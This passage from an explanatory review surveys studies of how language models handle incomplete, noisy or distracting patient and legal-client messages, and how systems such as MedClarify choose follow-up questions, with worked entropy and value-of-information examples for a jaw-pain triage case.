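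The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a placeholder also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a human reader too.

The models in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier, but a study from August 2026 found a similar weakness in medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is at the company Composo, tested language models that check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed only by one error, and counted how often the checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight designs, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught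 omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to machines.

Rewording the instructions did not make the checkers usable. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, because the model could check for specific facts instead of searching for whatever was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and had a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

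A rule-based symptom app has such a list built in, but a chatbot reading a patient's first message usually doesn't, and it has no transcript or original document to compare the message with. It has to infer from medical knowledge what a description of jaw pain should include.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which comes closer to that situation, models reviewed sets of acceptable answers and could add any that were missing. When a set lacked two members, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) found only 10% to 15% of them. A model with 72 billion found 37.5%, but it also added an average of 5.46 wrong answers to sets that were already complete, up from about 1.1. An intake assistant with the same tendency would catch more gaps, but only by asking many needless questions.

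### The same problem in legal advice

People who seek legal help without a lawyer often do not know which facts their case turns on. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite a survey of US federal courts that lists omitted material facts among the recurring problems in such people's filings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, tested this with 16 students, who read real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each and then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for law students. The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Depending on the model, only 4.2% to 7.3% of replies stated that the information was inadequate, while 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the verdict. Roughly another third did something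 sensible and discussed how the advice would change with the missing facts. One message asked about suing a neighbour who had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks, and mentioned a document the two had signed after an earlier quarrel. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the writer could "absolutely sue", without knowing whether the document had given the cornstalks to the neighbour. (Lou and Shin state that models silently assume omitted facts 41.1% of the time, but that number is Yang and colleagues' figure for unstated requirements and measures something else.)

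### From deleted facts to patients' omissions

A researcher who masks laboratory results deletes all of them, whatever they show, whereas what patients leave out depends on what they believe. Wong and colleagues note that patients typically report their main symptom but often omit its timeline, the circumstances, their medical history or their medicines. Someone with jaw pain who suspects a bad tooth may mention a new toothpaste but not that the pain starts when they climb stairs, which can be a sign of a heart problem. Their account then coherently describes a dental problem, so it is harder to question than a case with an obvious gap. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, is designed around clients who may deliberately conceal unfavourable details, and patients presumably do this too.

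A patient's biased account may do harm beyond leaving out facts. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a June 2026 study, six models were substantially less accurate at diagnosing simulated patients who gave biased accounts, and the weaker models were especially affected. Simulated patients had been a poor guide to human behaviour in Bean and colleagues' trial, but the result still suggests that testing a model only by deleting facts could make it look safer than it is.

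Selective omission can also work in the other direction, because a patient's silence carries some information. Suppose that 20% of people with jaw pain are sweating, that 70% of those people mention it, and that nobody else does. Among the people who don't mention sweating, (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7%, are sweating. If a researcher deletes every reference to sweating, whether or not the patient had it, the figure stays at 20%. A model that treats an unmentioned symptom as less likely would be right more often with these patients than on masked cases. The numbers are invented, but even a 7% chance of sweating is easily enough to justify asking about it when the possible cause is a heart attack.

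When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If an edited case still hints at the missing fact, the study will underestimate how much removing the fact reduces performance.

A more informative test would delete only the facts that decide the case, such as the sweating, and leave in the rest, including the toothpaste. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in law, using consultations that a language model wrote from 432 real judgments. Legal experts checked that each incomplete version lacked the facts on which the dispute turned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the court and 0 is no better than chance, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.646 with the complete consultations and 0.431 with the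 incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.623 to 0.428, so missing facts still impair recent models, at least in law.

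## What happens when irrelevant material is added: the MIT study of patient messages

The padded version of the jaw-pain message mentions a wedding, a seating plan and a new toothpaste, which are true but irrelevant. Patients' messages also contain errors such as typos and stray spaces, and their tone may be hesitant, dramatic or chatty. A model could treat the toothpaste as a clue, misread a garbled word, or take hesitation as a sign that the problem is mild.

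The best-known study of noise and tone is *The Medium is the Message*, a June 2025 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues. They rewrote patients' messages without changing the medical content and checked whether models' advice changed.

### Nine ways to rewrite a message

The researchers used 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, and 61 synthetic cancer cases, each pairing a patient summary written by GPT-4 with a patient's question. They had already removed cases in which gender matters medically, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

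They then altered each message in nine ways, one at a time. Five were simple text edits that added typos, extra white space or exclamations, or put everything in lower case or capitals. For the other four, they used a small model, Llama-3-8B, to swap the patient's gender, remove signs of gender, make the patient sound unsure, or make the language more colourful and informal. They chose changes that might reflect particular groups, such as typos and extra spaces for people with limited English or little experience of computers, and unsure language for people with health anxiety.

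GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. All four are now long out of date. Llama-3-8B also recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, come in for a visit, or get a resource such as a lab test or referral.

A model can give different advice when it receives the same message twice, so the researchers measured how often that happened and subtracted that rate. The table shows the remaining effect on self-care advice, in percentage points.

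| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to self-care | Advice wrongly changed to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamations | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
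| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The researchers summarise these effects as averaging about 7, 5 and 4 points, although the nine rows average closer to 8, 4 and 4. The paper's 7 to 9 percent figure covers changes both towards and away from self-management, although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes it as an increase in self-management suggestions. The shift towards self-care was smaller, and for typos it was too small to distinguish from chance.

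Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though the models wrongly switched to recommending self-care more often, so other answers must have improved. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending a needless one. A model can therefore become more dangerous while its accuracy stays the same.

The colourful messages had the largest effect but are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B wrote them, and a rewrite that makes a patient sound more dramatic can easily exaggerate or blur a symptom. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the rewrites by hand. The lower-case messages are easier to interpret because removing capitals changes none of the words, and the advice still moved towards self-care by about five points.

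### Women, men and conversations

For most of the changes to the messages, models changed their advice on whether to come in for a visit more often for women than for men, and they more often wrongly told women not to come in. Self-care advice varied more for men, but models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home. After the researchers added white space, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gender gaps also appeared when the researchers removed signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed.

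Some of this may be because the women's and men's messages described different problems. If a few more of the women's cases were borderline, their advice would be easier to change. Gender can also matter in a condition that affects both sexes. In one of the Reddit posts, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. A widely used score for that decision has counted being female as a risk factor, so swapping her gender is not quite an irrelevant change.

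The conversational test used 1,333 cases written by clinicians and asked for a diagnosis instead of triage advice. The models received each case as a written vignette, a conversation over several turns, a single turn, or a summary of the conversation. The researchers left out the two changes of tone because no patient had written the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in the longer conversations and by 7.5 points when the models read the vignette, although the researchers conclude that conversation amplifies the problem. The task, rather than the conversation, seems to explain why accuracy fell here but held steady overall in the first experiment. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* supports this reading, since its six models scored within six points of their written-test accuracy in ordinary conversations.

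### Whether people react in the same way

A model's sensitivity to tone would matter less if doctors were just as sensitive. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models, again including GPT-4, with 36 medical students. They asked directly for yes-or-no answers on self-care, a visit and further resources, and concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

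Their measure makes that conclusion doubtful. They used mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the altered one. It is limited by how much the answers vary from case to case. A model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes an answer scores only 0.14 bits, while an equally stable student who recommends it in 40% of cases scores 0.97 bits, so the model looks much worse. The models in this study recommended self-care in almost no cases, so their low scores could partly reflect constant caution.

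The researchers used GPT-4 to turn written cases into conversations and then into summaries. They counted changed answers directly, and the students changed their answers more often than the models. After reading the summaries, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have dropped or softened details that the students needed. Intake assistants often pass a summary to a clinician, so even a summary that looks faithful could change the clinician's decision.

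### Sentences that point to a wrong answer

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) examines how models handle irrelevant details, which typos and changes in tone don't test. Its benchmark, MedDistractQA, consists of MedQA exam questions with an added sentence that has a medical association but no bearing on the patient. One question describes a drowsy man with slurred speech who smells of alcohol. When the question also mentioned that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of low blood sugar, GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause and cited the candy.

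Other sentences used a medical term in a joke. A boy with bloody urine compared the plot of a mystery novel to single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o treated this as a clue to the virus that had infected him. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 17.9 points across the models. Proprietary models lost about 4 points on average and general open models about 11, while the reasoning models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost the least. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference.

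These losses probably overstate the effect a stray remark would have in a chat. Exam writers seldom mention low blood sugar without a reason, so a model has some grounds for treating it as relevant. The added sentence also named one of the answer options, whereas a patient gives the assistant no list to choose from. However, patients do mention what happened to a relative or neighbour, often because they suspect they have the same thing.

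*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. A model wrote eight distracting sentences for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that most strongly drew a reference model away from the right answer. The scores of nine open-weight models, including medical and reasoning ones, fell by 19 to 32 points. A model can evidently identify a sentence as irrelevant and still use it. In one example, the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and the question is what the patient's blood cells look like. Llama-3.1-8B described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning, then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells.

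The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by blocking attention to the added sentence, so that later tokens could not draw on it. Average accuracy across four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the score without the sentence. In practice nobody marks the distracting sentence, so their method has to find it. It blocks each sentence in turn and picks the one that most affects the model's current answer. That sentence may be the key symptom, so the method then compares the model's internal representation of the sentence with that of the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if the two match poorly. This recovered 17 to 23 points in three models and lowered accuracy by about 2 points on questions with no distraction.

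A parrot is easy to single out because it has nothing to do with blood disease. In an account of an aching jaw, the method might fail to remove the toothpaste because it seems related. It might also remove a mention of pain when brushing the hair, which seems out of place but can be a sign of inflamed arteries. The researchers did not test cases like these, which are much closer to what a patient would write.

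### A study in which noise did little harm

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The study added typos, replaced words with ones that sound alike, or removed words. It tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of text-classification model. In 151 of 270 comparisons, or 56%, performance improved or fell by less than 5%.

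The 270 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from 72 combinations of model, task and type and amount of damage, each scored in three or four ways. When each combination is counted once, performance was stable or better in 40 of the 72, the same share as in the 270 comparisons. It improved in only five (7%), compared with 14% of the 270, and fell to less than half its original level in four.

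This result is compatible with the MIT study, partly because the tasks were so different. The models in Joshi's study judged the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and answered questions about clinical notes. An abstract about gallbladder cancer contains many words that indicate its subject, so losing a few letters from one of them changes little, but the urgency of a patient's message may depend on a single word.

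The studies also counted different things. Suppose a model gives the right advice on 80 of 100 messages, and adding typos makes four right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. Joshi's method would record no change, while the MIT method would record eight changed answers. Even with the average unchanged, the four new errors would matter if they meant telling seriously ill patients to stay at home.

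Two further studies show the same difference. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how models allocate medical care between two patients. It added facts such as whether a patient's case number was odd or even, and found no systematic shift towards either patient. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted either repeated evidence or irrelevant text into diagnostic cases. Neither added any information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Random variation may account for part of this, but many individual answers can change without any overall shift.

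The effect of noise also depends on which words it damages. In the examples Joshi inspected, errors in words such as "in" or "off" made little difference, while errors in key medical terms lowered performance. Some errors improved it. A model classified the gallbladder abstract as about tumours, although the dataset's label was digestive disease, and switched to the expected label when the word "cancer" was garbled. This counts as an improvement in the study, but overlooking the word "cancer" would be a fault in an intake assistant.

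Newer models still have trouble with some kinds of noise. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find missing or added lines in contracts, computer code and maths problems. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst with a moderate number of inserted spaces, and partly recovered when every letter stood alone. But GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku solved nearly all of a set of school maths problems written this way. Triage is more like solving maths problems than finding missing or added lines, because it requires understanding what the text means, not matching it exactly.

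### Long, unclear and contradictory accounts

Extra material can also affect what the assistant leaves out of its reply. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 on 2,075 mental-health questions that GPT-4o had written from combinations of background, topic, situation and tone. Human reviewers found that 13.2% of the replies omitted something clinically important, such as advice to get professional help. The figure was 36.2% for questions about crisis and suicide.

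Incomplete replies tended to follow longer descriptions of the person's situation. The researchers matched 135 incomplete replies with complete replies to questions similar in background, topic and tone. The descriptions averaged 21.6 words in the incomplete group and 12.9 in the complete group. Those in the incomplete group were also harder to read and had more pronouns whose meaning was unclear. The difference in length is only about nine words, so it is hardly evidence about long life stories. It also doesn't show that length caused the omissions, since a more complicated situation takes more words to describe and calls for a fuller answer. The study tested only one model, from 2024.

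The evidence that tone leads to incomplete replies is weaker. Knowing whether a message was hopeless, anxious or confused helped a statistical model predict incomplete replies, but the tone labels did not differ significantly once the researchers had matched the other features.

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) collects 692 doctor–patient dialogues in English and Chinese that contain contradictions, false medical claims, self-diagnoses or resistance to care. In one dialogue from the paper, a patient first appears to report no hospital stays and then remembers a caesarean section. When a patient made contradictory statements, models often adopted one of them without asking which was right, and they rarely corrected themselves when the conversation continued.

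Warning a model about these problems reduced the failures but created others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 14 to 5, but its needless corrections of ordinary patients rose from none to 23. GPT-5 had only 3 failures without a warning, which left little room for improvement. Small differences between models mean little because GPT-4o counted the failures and needless corrections, and it agreed with human reviewers only about 78% of the time.

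Patients who merely speak unclearly seem to be less of a problem. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned simulated patients in 85 cases. The models averaged 78.8% accuracy with cooperative patients, 79.5% with vague ones and 81.2% with incoherent ones. The incoherent patients talked more and so revealed slightly more of the relevant facts. Human patients under stress may not reveal as much.

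### Missing and extraneous information on the same cases

Removing the laboratory findings lowered a model's score by 19.8 points in Wong and colleagues' test, and adding the sentences that Hong and colleagues selected lowered nine models' scores by 19 to 32 points. These results don't show that distraction does more harm than missing facts, because the size of each loss depends on how much the researchers removed or how misleading a sentence they added. With the milder sentences from MedDistractQA, the same nine models lost only 7 to 13 points on the same exam questions. The studies also differ in their models, cases and units, and a fall in accuracy can't be compared directly with the percentage of answers that changed.

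A fair comparison of missing and irrelevant information has to vary both on the same cases. Only four studies come close, and none measures whether patients receive the right disposition.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used cases from 15 clinical scoring systems, in which a total above a threshold leads to a particular decision. One system gives points for stroke risk factors, and two points count as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two, so the remaining facts cannot change the result. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes has one point. If the patient's age and stroke history are unknown, the total could be anywhere from one to four, so the decision is still open.

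The researchers showed models two incomplete cases, one already settled by the information given and one still open, and asked which had enough information. They then added either a relevant fact or an irrelevant sentence of the same length to one of the cases, without changing which case was settled. Adding a relevant fact made models more likely to judge that a case had enough information, even when it did not, while adding an irrelevant sentence made them less likely to do so, even when the case was already settled.

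| Error rate when choosing the settled case | No addition | Relevant fact added to the open case | Irrelevant sentence added to the settled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 34.2% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with maximum reasoning | 1.7% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning | 42.5% | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning | 12.5% | 23.3% | 14.2% |

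Reasoning removed most of the effect of the irrelevant sentence. The effect of the relevant fact persisted in most of the models, although for GPT-5.5 it was four more errors in 120 pairs, which could be chance. For intake, this suggests that a message with several relevant facts but not the decisive one may be riskier than a message full of irrelevant details. Someone who gives their age, the time the pain began and a list of medicines may seem to have said enough without mentioning the stairs or the sweating. But the cases were only a few lines long, and the models had to choose between two of them, which an intake assistant never does.

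*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) also compared the effects of irrelevant and critical facts by removing one kind or the other from patients' profiles. A system then assessed whether the patient suited a clinical trial, using 100 edited profiles of each kind. Its confidence that it had enough information fell only slightly when irrelevant facts were removed, and fell further when critical ones were. An intake assistant should respond the same way, although the test did not add irrelevant facts.

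Joshi's study compares missing words with surface noise on the same texts. Removing words did more harm than typos or sound-alike words:

| Damage to the text | Stable or improved | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

This makes sense, because a reader can often correct "diabtes" but cannot restore a missing word. The amounts of damage were not equivalent, though. The heaviest setting removed half of the words, far more than a patient would leave out by accident.

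Luo and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by 9.9 points when patients withheld facts and by 22.4 points when they invented symptoms. In one case, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo might hide how briefly each attack lasts, or might claim to have slurred speech, which points to a stroke-like attack. Invented symptoms are false, and a true but irrelevant remark about toothpaste would probably do less damage. The result therefore doesn't show whether missing or irrelevant information is worse.

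In the hardest test of withholding, where patients also tried to control the conversation, models that asked more questions lost less of the relevant information. Models could not use questions to correct invented symptoms in the same way, because the patient kept to the story. Even for withheld facts, asking more questions helped the diagnosis only slightly. When patients only withheld facts, the two models that asked the most questions lost 10 points of accuracy on average, and the two that asked the fewest lost about 12.

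An assistant can recover a missing fact by asking for it, if the patient knows it and is willing to share it. Irrelevant material is already in the message, so the assistant has to select what matters, and further questions may bring more irrelevant material along with the answer. Sometimes a question can also help with the selection. For example, asking the 58-year-old about chewing would help the assistant judge whether the remark about hair-brushing matters.

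## How a system chooses its next question: MedClarify and its rivals

An assistant that has read only "I'm 58 and my jaw is aching. It came on this morning" could ask which tooth hurts, whether the patient grinds their teeth, or what they were doing when the pain began. Patients will answer only so many questions, so the order matters. An ordinary chatbot writes one question as part of its reply. MedClarify, which Wong and colleagues published in February 2026, drafts several questions, scores each one and asks the highest-scoring.

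### How MedClarify scores a question

The system works in rounds. In each round, a language model reads the case so far and lists five candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence score between 0.1 and 1. The scores need to rank the diagnoses sensibly, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

The model then drafts five questions. Four compare the leading diagnosis with one of the others, and the model tries to write each so that the answer could rule out the leading diagnosis and support the alternative. The fifth is meant to find diseases not yet on the list.

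To compare the questions, MedClarify uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the candidate diagnoses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain, and two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a yes-or-no question is the amount by which the answer should reduce entropy on average:

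Gain = *H*(before) − [*P*(yes) × *H*(after yes) + *P*(no) × *H*(after no)]

MedClarify estimates this by asking the model for two new lists of diagnoses, one assuming the patient says yes and the other assuming the patient says no. However, it gives each answer a weight of ½, regardless of how likely the answer is.

The full score combines information gain with two other terms:

Score = 0.5 × gain + 0.35 × divergence + 0.15 × breadth

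Divergence adjusts for related diagnoses. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the diagnoses on the "yes" list and those on the "no" list. The system finds each diagnosis in the International Classification of Diseases and compares their chapters, using similarity values that a language model estimated in advance. A question that separates lung disease from heart disease therefore scores higher than one that separates two types of pneumonia.

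Breadth is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, averaged over the two lists. It favours questions that keep several diagnoses under consideration, which reduces the risk of overlooking a rare condition. It partly counteracts information gain, which favours questions that concentrate the probability on a few diagnoses.

Once the patient has answered, MedClarify updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

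*P*(diagnosis | answer) ∝ *P*(answer | diagnosis) × *P*(diagnosis)

After each answer, the system multiplies each diagnosis's current probability by the probability that a patient with that condition would give that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Wong and colleagues included this step because a model that scores the diagnoses afresh each round tends to focus on the same few details and lose information from earlier answers. A diagnosis added to the list late starts with the average probability of the others. The system also flattens the probabilities slightly after each update so that it doesn't become confident too quickly.

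The system stops asking questions after ten rounds, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or leads the next one by more than 85 percentage points. The last rule would let it stop with a dental problem at 90% and a heart attack at 4%.

### Asking at all and asking well

In the hardest test, Wong and colleagues hid everything except the patient's demographic details and main symptom. A simulated patient had the complete case and could reveal one fact per question. They compared MedClarify, running on Llama-3.3-70B, with the same model answering immediately and with an unguided version that asked questions without scoring them. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was correct.

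| Information and method | NEJM Image Challenge | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete case, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Masked case, no questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% |
| Masked case, unguided questions | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| Masked case, MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% |

On average, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than answering immediately but only 5.7 points more than unguided questioning, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Some of the remaining 5.7 points may come from the Bayesian update rather than from better questions.

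MedClarify used an average of 8.96 questions per case, compared with 9.81 for the unguided version. Both were close to the limit of ten, which is a lot of questions for a patient who may be having a heart attack. MedClarify's accuracy advantage was smaller with a stronger model. With GPT-5.1, accuracy on the 129 MediQ cases rose from 48.1% with unguided questions to 50.4% with MedClarify, a difference of about three cases.

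MedClarify's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the unguided version's did, with an average gap of 0.16 compared with 0.37. This would help a clinician decide how far to trust the list.

Diagnostic accuracy is only loosely related to good triage, as one published example shows. A 50-year-old man had felt severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The unguided version asked about his legs, left arm and heartbeat, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. The test counts the unguided version's answer as a failure, but either diagnosis should have sent the man to hospital.

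### Two questions for the patient with jaw pain

A question can be informative without being useful for triage, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the 58-year-old's short message leaves three possible explanations, and the assistant can ask one of two questions.

| | Heart attack | Dental problem | Jaw-joint strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before asking | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
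| Probability of yes to "Do you grind your teeth?" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of yes to "Did it start with exertion or sweating?" | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The initial entropy is 1.22 bits. If the assistant asks about grinding, the patient has a 44.5% chance of saying yes. A yes raises the probability of joint strain to 72%, while a no raises the probability of a dental problem to 79%. The entropy falls to 1.01 bits after a yes and 0.92 after a no, a weighted average of 0.96, so the expected gain from asking is about 0.26 bits.

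The patient has only an 8.75% chance of answering yes to the question about exertion or sweating. If the answer is no, the entropy is 1.06 bits. If it is yes, the probability of a heart attack rises from 5% to 46%, and the entropy rises to 1.53 bits because all three explanations are now plausible. The average entropy, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 1.10 bits, so the expected gain is only about 0.12 bits.

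By this measure, the question about grinding is more than twice as good as the one about exertion. The exertion question scores poorly partly because its most important answer, yes, makes the assistant less certain. MedClarify's equal weights would lower its gain further, to about −0.07 bits, because they treat that unlikely answer as though it had a 50% chance.

The other two terms in MedClarify's score do not change the ranking here. Divergence depends on which diagnoses are on each list, not on their probabilities, so it is the same for both questions if all three explanations stay on both lists. Breadth favours the exertion question, but not by enough to change the ranking. Without the shared divergence term, the scores are about 0.21 for grinding and 0.07 for exertion. A real run would have five candidate diagnoses and might turn out differently, but the formula would still not account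 for the harm of missing a heart attack.

The value of information does take harm into account. It measures how much an answer is expected to improve the decision:

Value = lowest expected loss without asking − average of the lowest expected losses after each answer

Suppose missing a heart attack carries a loss of 50 and a needless emergency visit a loss of 1. If the probability of a heart attack is 5% and the system asks nothing more, keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while sending the patient to hospital has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Hospital is the better choice whenever the probability of a heart attack is above 1/51, or about 2%.

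If the patient says they grind their teeth, the probability of a heart attack falls to 3.4%. If they say they don't, it rises to 6.3%. Both figures are above 2%, so the assistant should send the patient to hospital whatever the answer, and the question therefore has a value of 0.

The exertion question can change the decision. If the patient answers yes, they should go to hospital, and the expected loss is 0.54. If they answer no, the probability of a heart attack is 1.1%, so they should stay at home, and the expected loss is 0.55. Asking the question reduces the expected loss from 0.95 to about 0.55, so the value of asking it is 0.40.

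The question that reduces uncertainty most can therefore differ from the one that reduces harm most. A dentist needs to know whether the pain comes from a tooth or a joint, but the answer does not affect the decision to call an ambulance.

But the value of information depends heavily on the penalty assigned to each kind of error. Among 1,000 such patients, the exertion question would reduce needless emergency visits from 950 to about 48, but 10 of the 50 patients with heart attacks would answer no and stay at home. If the penalty for a missed heart attack is 99 units instead of 50, the threshold for going to hospital falls to 1%. Patients who answer no are still above that threshold and should go anyway, so this question also has a value of 0.

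Looking only one question ahead can also be misleading. Suppose the assistant has a second question that is just as revealing, and that the two answers are independent for patients with the same condition. A no to both would lower the probability of a heart attack to about 0.2%, low enough for the patient to stay at home even with the loss from a missed heart attack set at 99. Together, the questions would reduce the expected loss from 0.95 to about 0.29, although each has a value of 0 on its own.

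### Big changes in the wrong direction

The jaw-pain calculation assumes the assistant knows how likely each answer is for each condition. A real system relies on a model's estimates, and an answer can change those estimates without making them more accurate.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested how well a model chooses what to ask, using 181 cases it had diagnosed correctly with complete information. In one condition, the model started with the opening details and requested facts one at a time. In the other, it saw the whole case without the diagnosis and picked out the most useful facts, and a fresh run then tried to diagnose the case from those facts alone. The model was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests, compared with 73.5% when given three facts chosen in hindsight.

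The model's probabilities shifted by fairly similar amounts with requested facts and with facts chosen in hindsight. After three steps, the average shift on a standard measure was 0.53 with requested facts and 0.63 with facts chosen in hindsight. But the probability of the correct diagnosis rose by only 8 percentage points with requested facts, compared with 30 points with those chosen in hindsight. Some of the requested facts made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

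About 25% of the requests repeated a fact the model already had, and another 16% matched nothing in the case. Giving the model a menu of possible requests, with the results hidden, did not improve its accuracy after three requests.

Hindsight is an unfair standard because nobody can know whether a test will be abnormal before doing it. The comparison still shows that the model could use the important facts when it had them. Ling took cases the model had got wrong and added the highest-ranked fact it had missed. This corrected the diagnosis more often than adding a control fact from the same case, by 39 percentage points. The model in these experiments was GPT-5.5 according to the main text but DeepSeek V3.2 according to the appendix, so it is unclear which one produced the results.

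### Questions from a map of diseases

A knowledge graph is a network of facts that links, for example, a disease to its symptoms, causes and risk factors. It can supply some of the medical structure that a model may fail to use by itself. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) built one with 338 diseases and 3,935 links from the diagnostic decision trees in medical textbooks.

The system first uses a small language model to estimate the probability of every disease in the graph from the conversation so far. Starting from the two most likely diseases, it follows links to their symptoms and risk factors, then to other diseases that share them, and then to the features of those diseases. It drops any competing disease with a probability of 0.5% or less. A second model uses the remaining facts to generate either a question or a diagnosis.

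This design suits the patient with jaw pain. If the graph listed jaw pain as a symptom of both dental disease and heart attack, the system could start from dental disease, reach heart attack through the shared symptom, and ask about sweating. A heart attack with a probability of 5% would easily stay on the list.

Won and colleagues tested the system on 275 simulated patients based on real emergency department records. They instructed the simulator to be vague about features such as the location and onset of symptoms. In a blind comparison of 41 dialogues, physicians preferred the vague simulator's replies in 46% of cases and the original simulator's in 24%.

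| System | Score for the first-choice diagnosis | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the graph | 21.8% | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the graph and disease probabilities | 24.3% | 14.1 |
| Small model trained to use both | 25.0% | 6.9 |

GPT-4.1-mini did better with the graph, but its conversations were about twice as long, so some of the improvement may come from asking more questions. The small trained model is better evidence for the method, since it did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini in half as many turns. All the scores are low, though, and both models are old by current standards.

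Four physicians also played patients in 20 conversations with the system. They rated its questions 4.25 out of 5 for clinical authenticity but only 3.5 for how essential they were to the diagnosis. They noted that it sometimes did not ask enough about warning symptoms or medical history. This is a serious weakness for triage, and it suggests that the system may not ask about the most dangerous possibility even when its graph contains the relevant links.

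A graph also limits what the system can diagnose. About 26% of the emergency records with a specific disease label involved diseases outside the graph, and Won and colleagues left these out of the main test. On a separate set of such cases, the original system never named the right disease. When the researchers added "Other" as a possible diagnosis, it appeared among the top four answers in 90% of these cases, but the system became somewhat less accurate on diseases in the graph. For intake, recognising that a case falls outside the graph may be enough if a clinician is available to take over.

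### Training a model to ask

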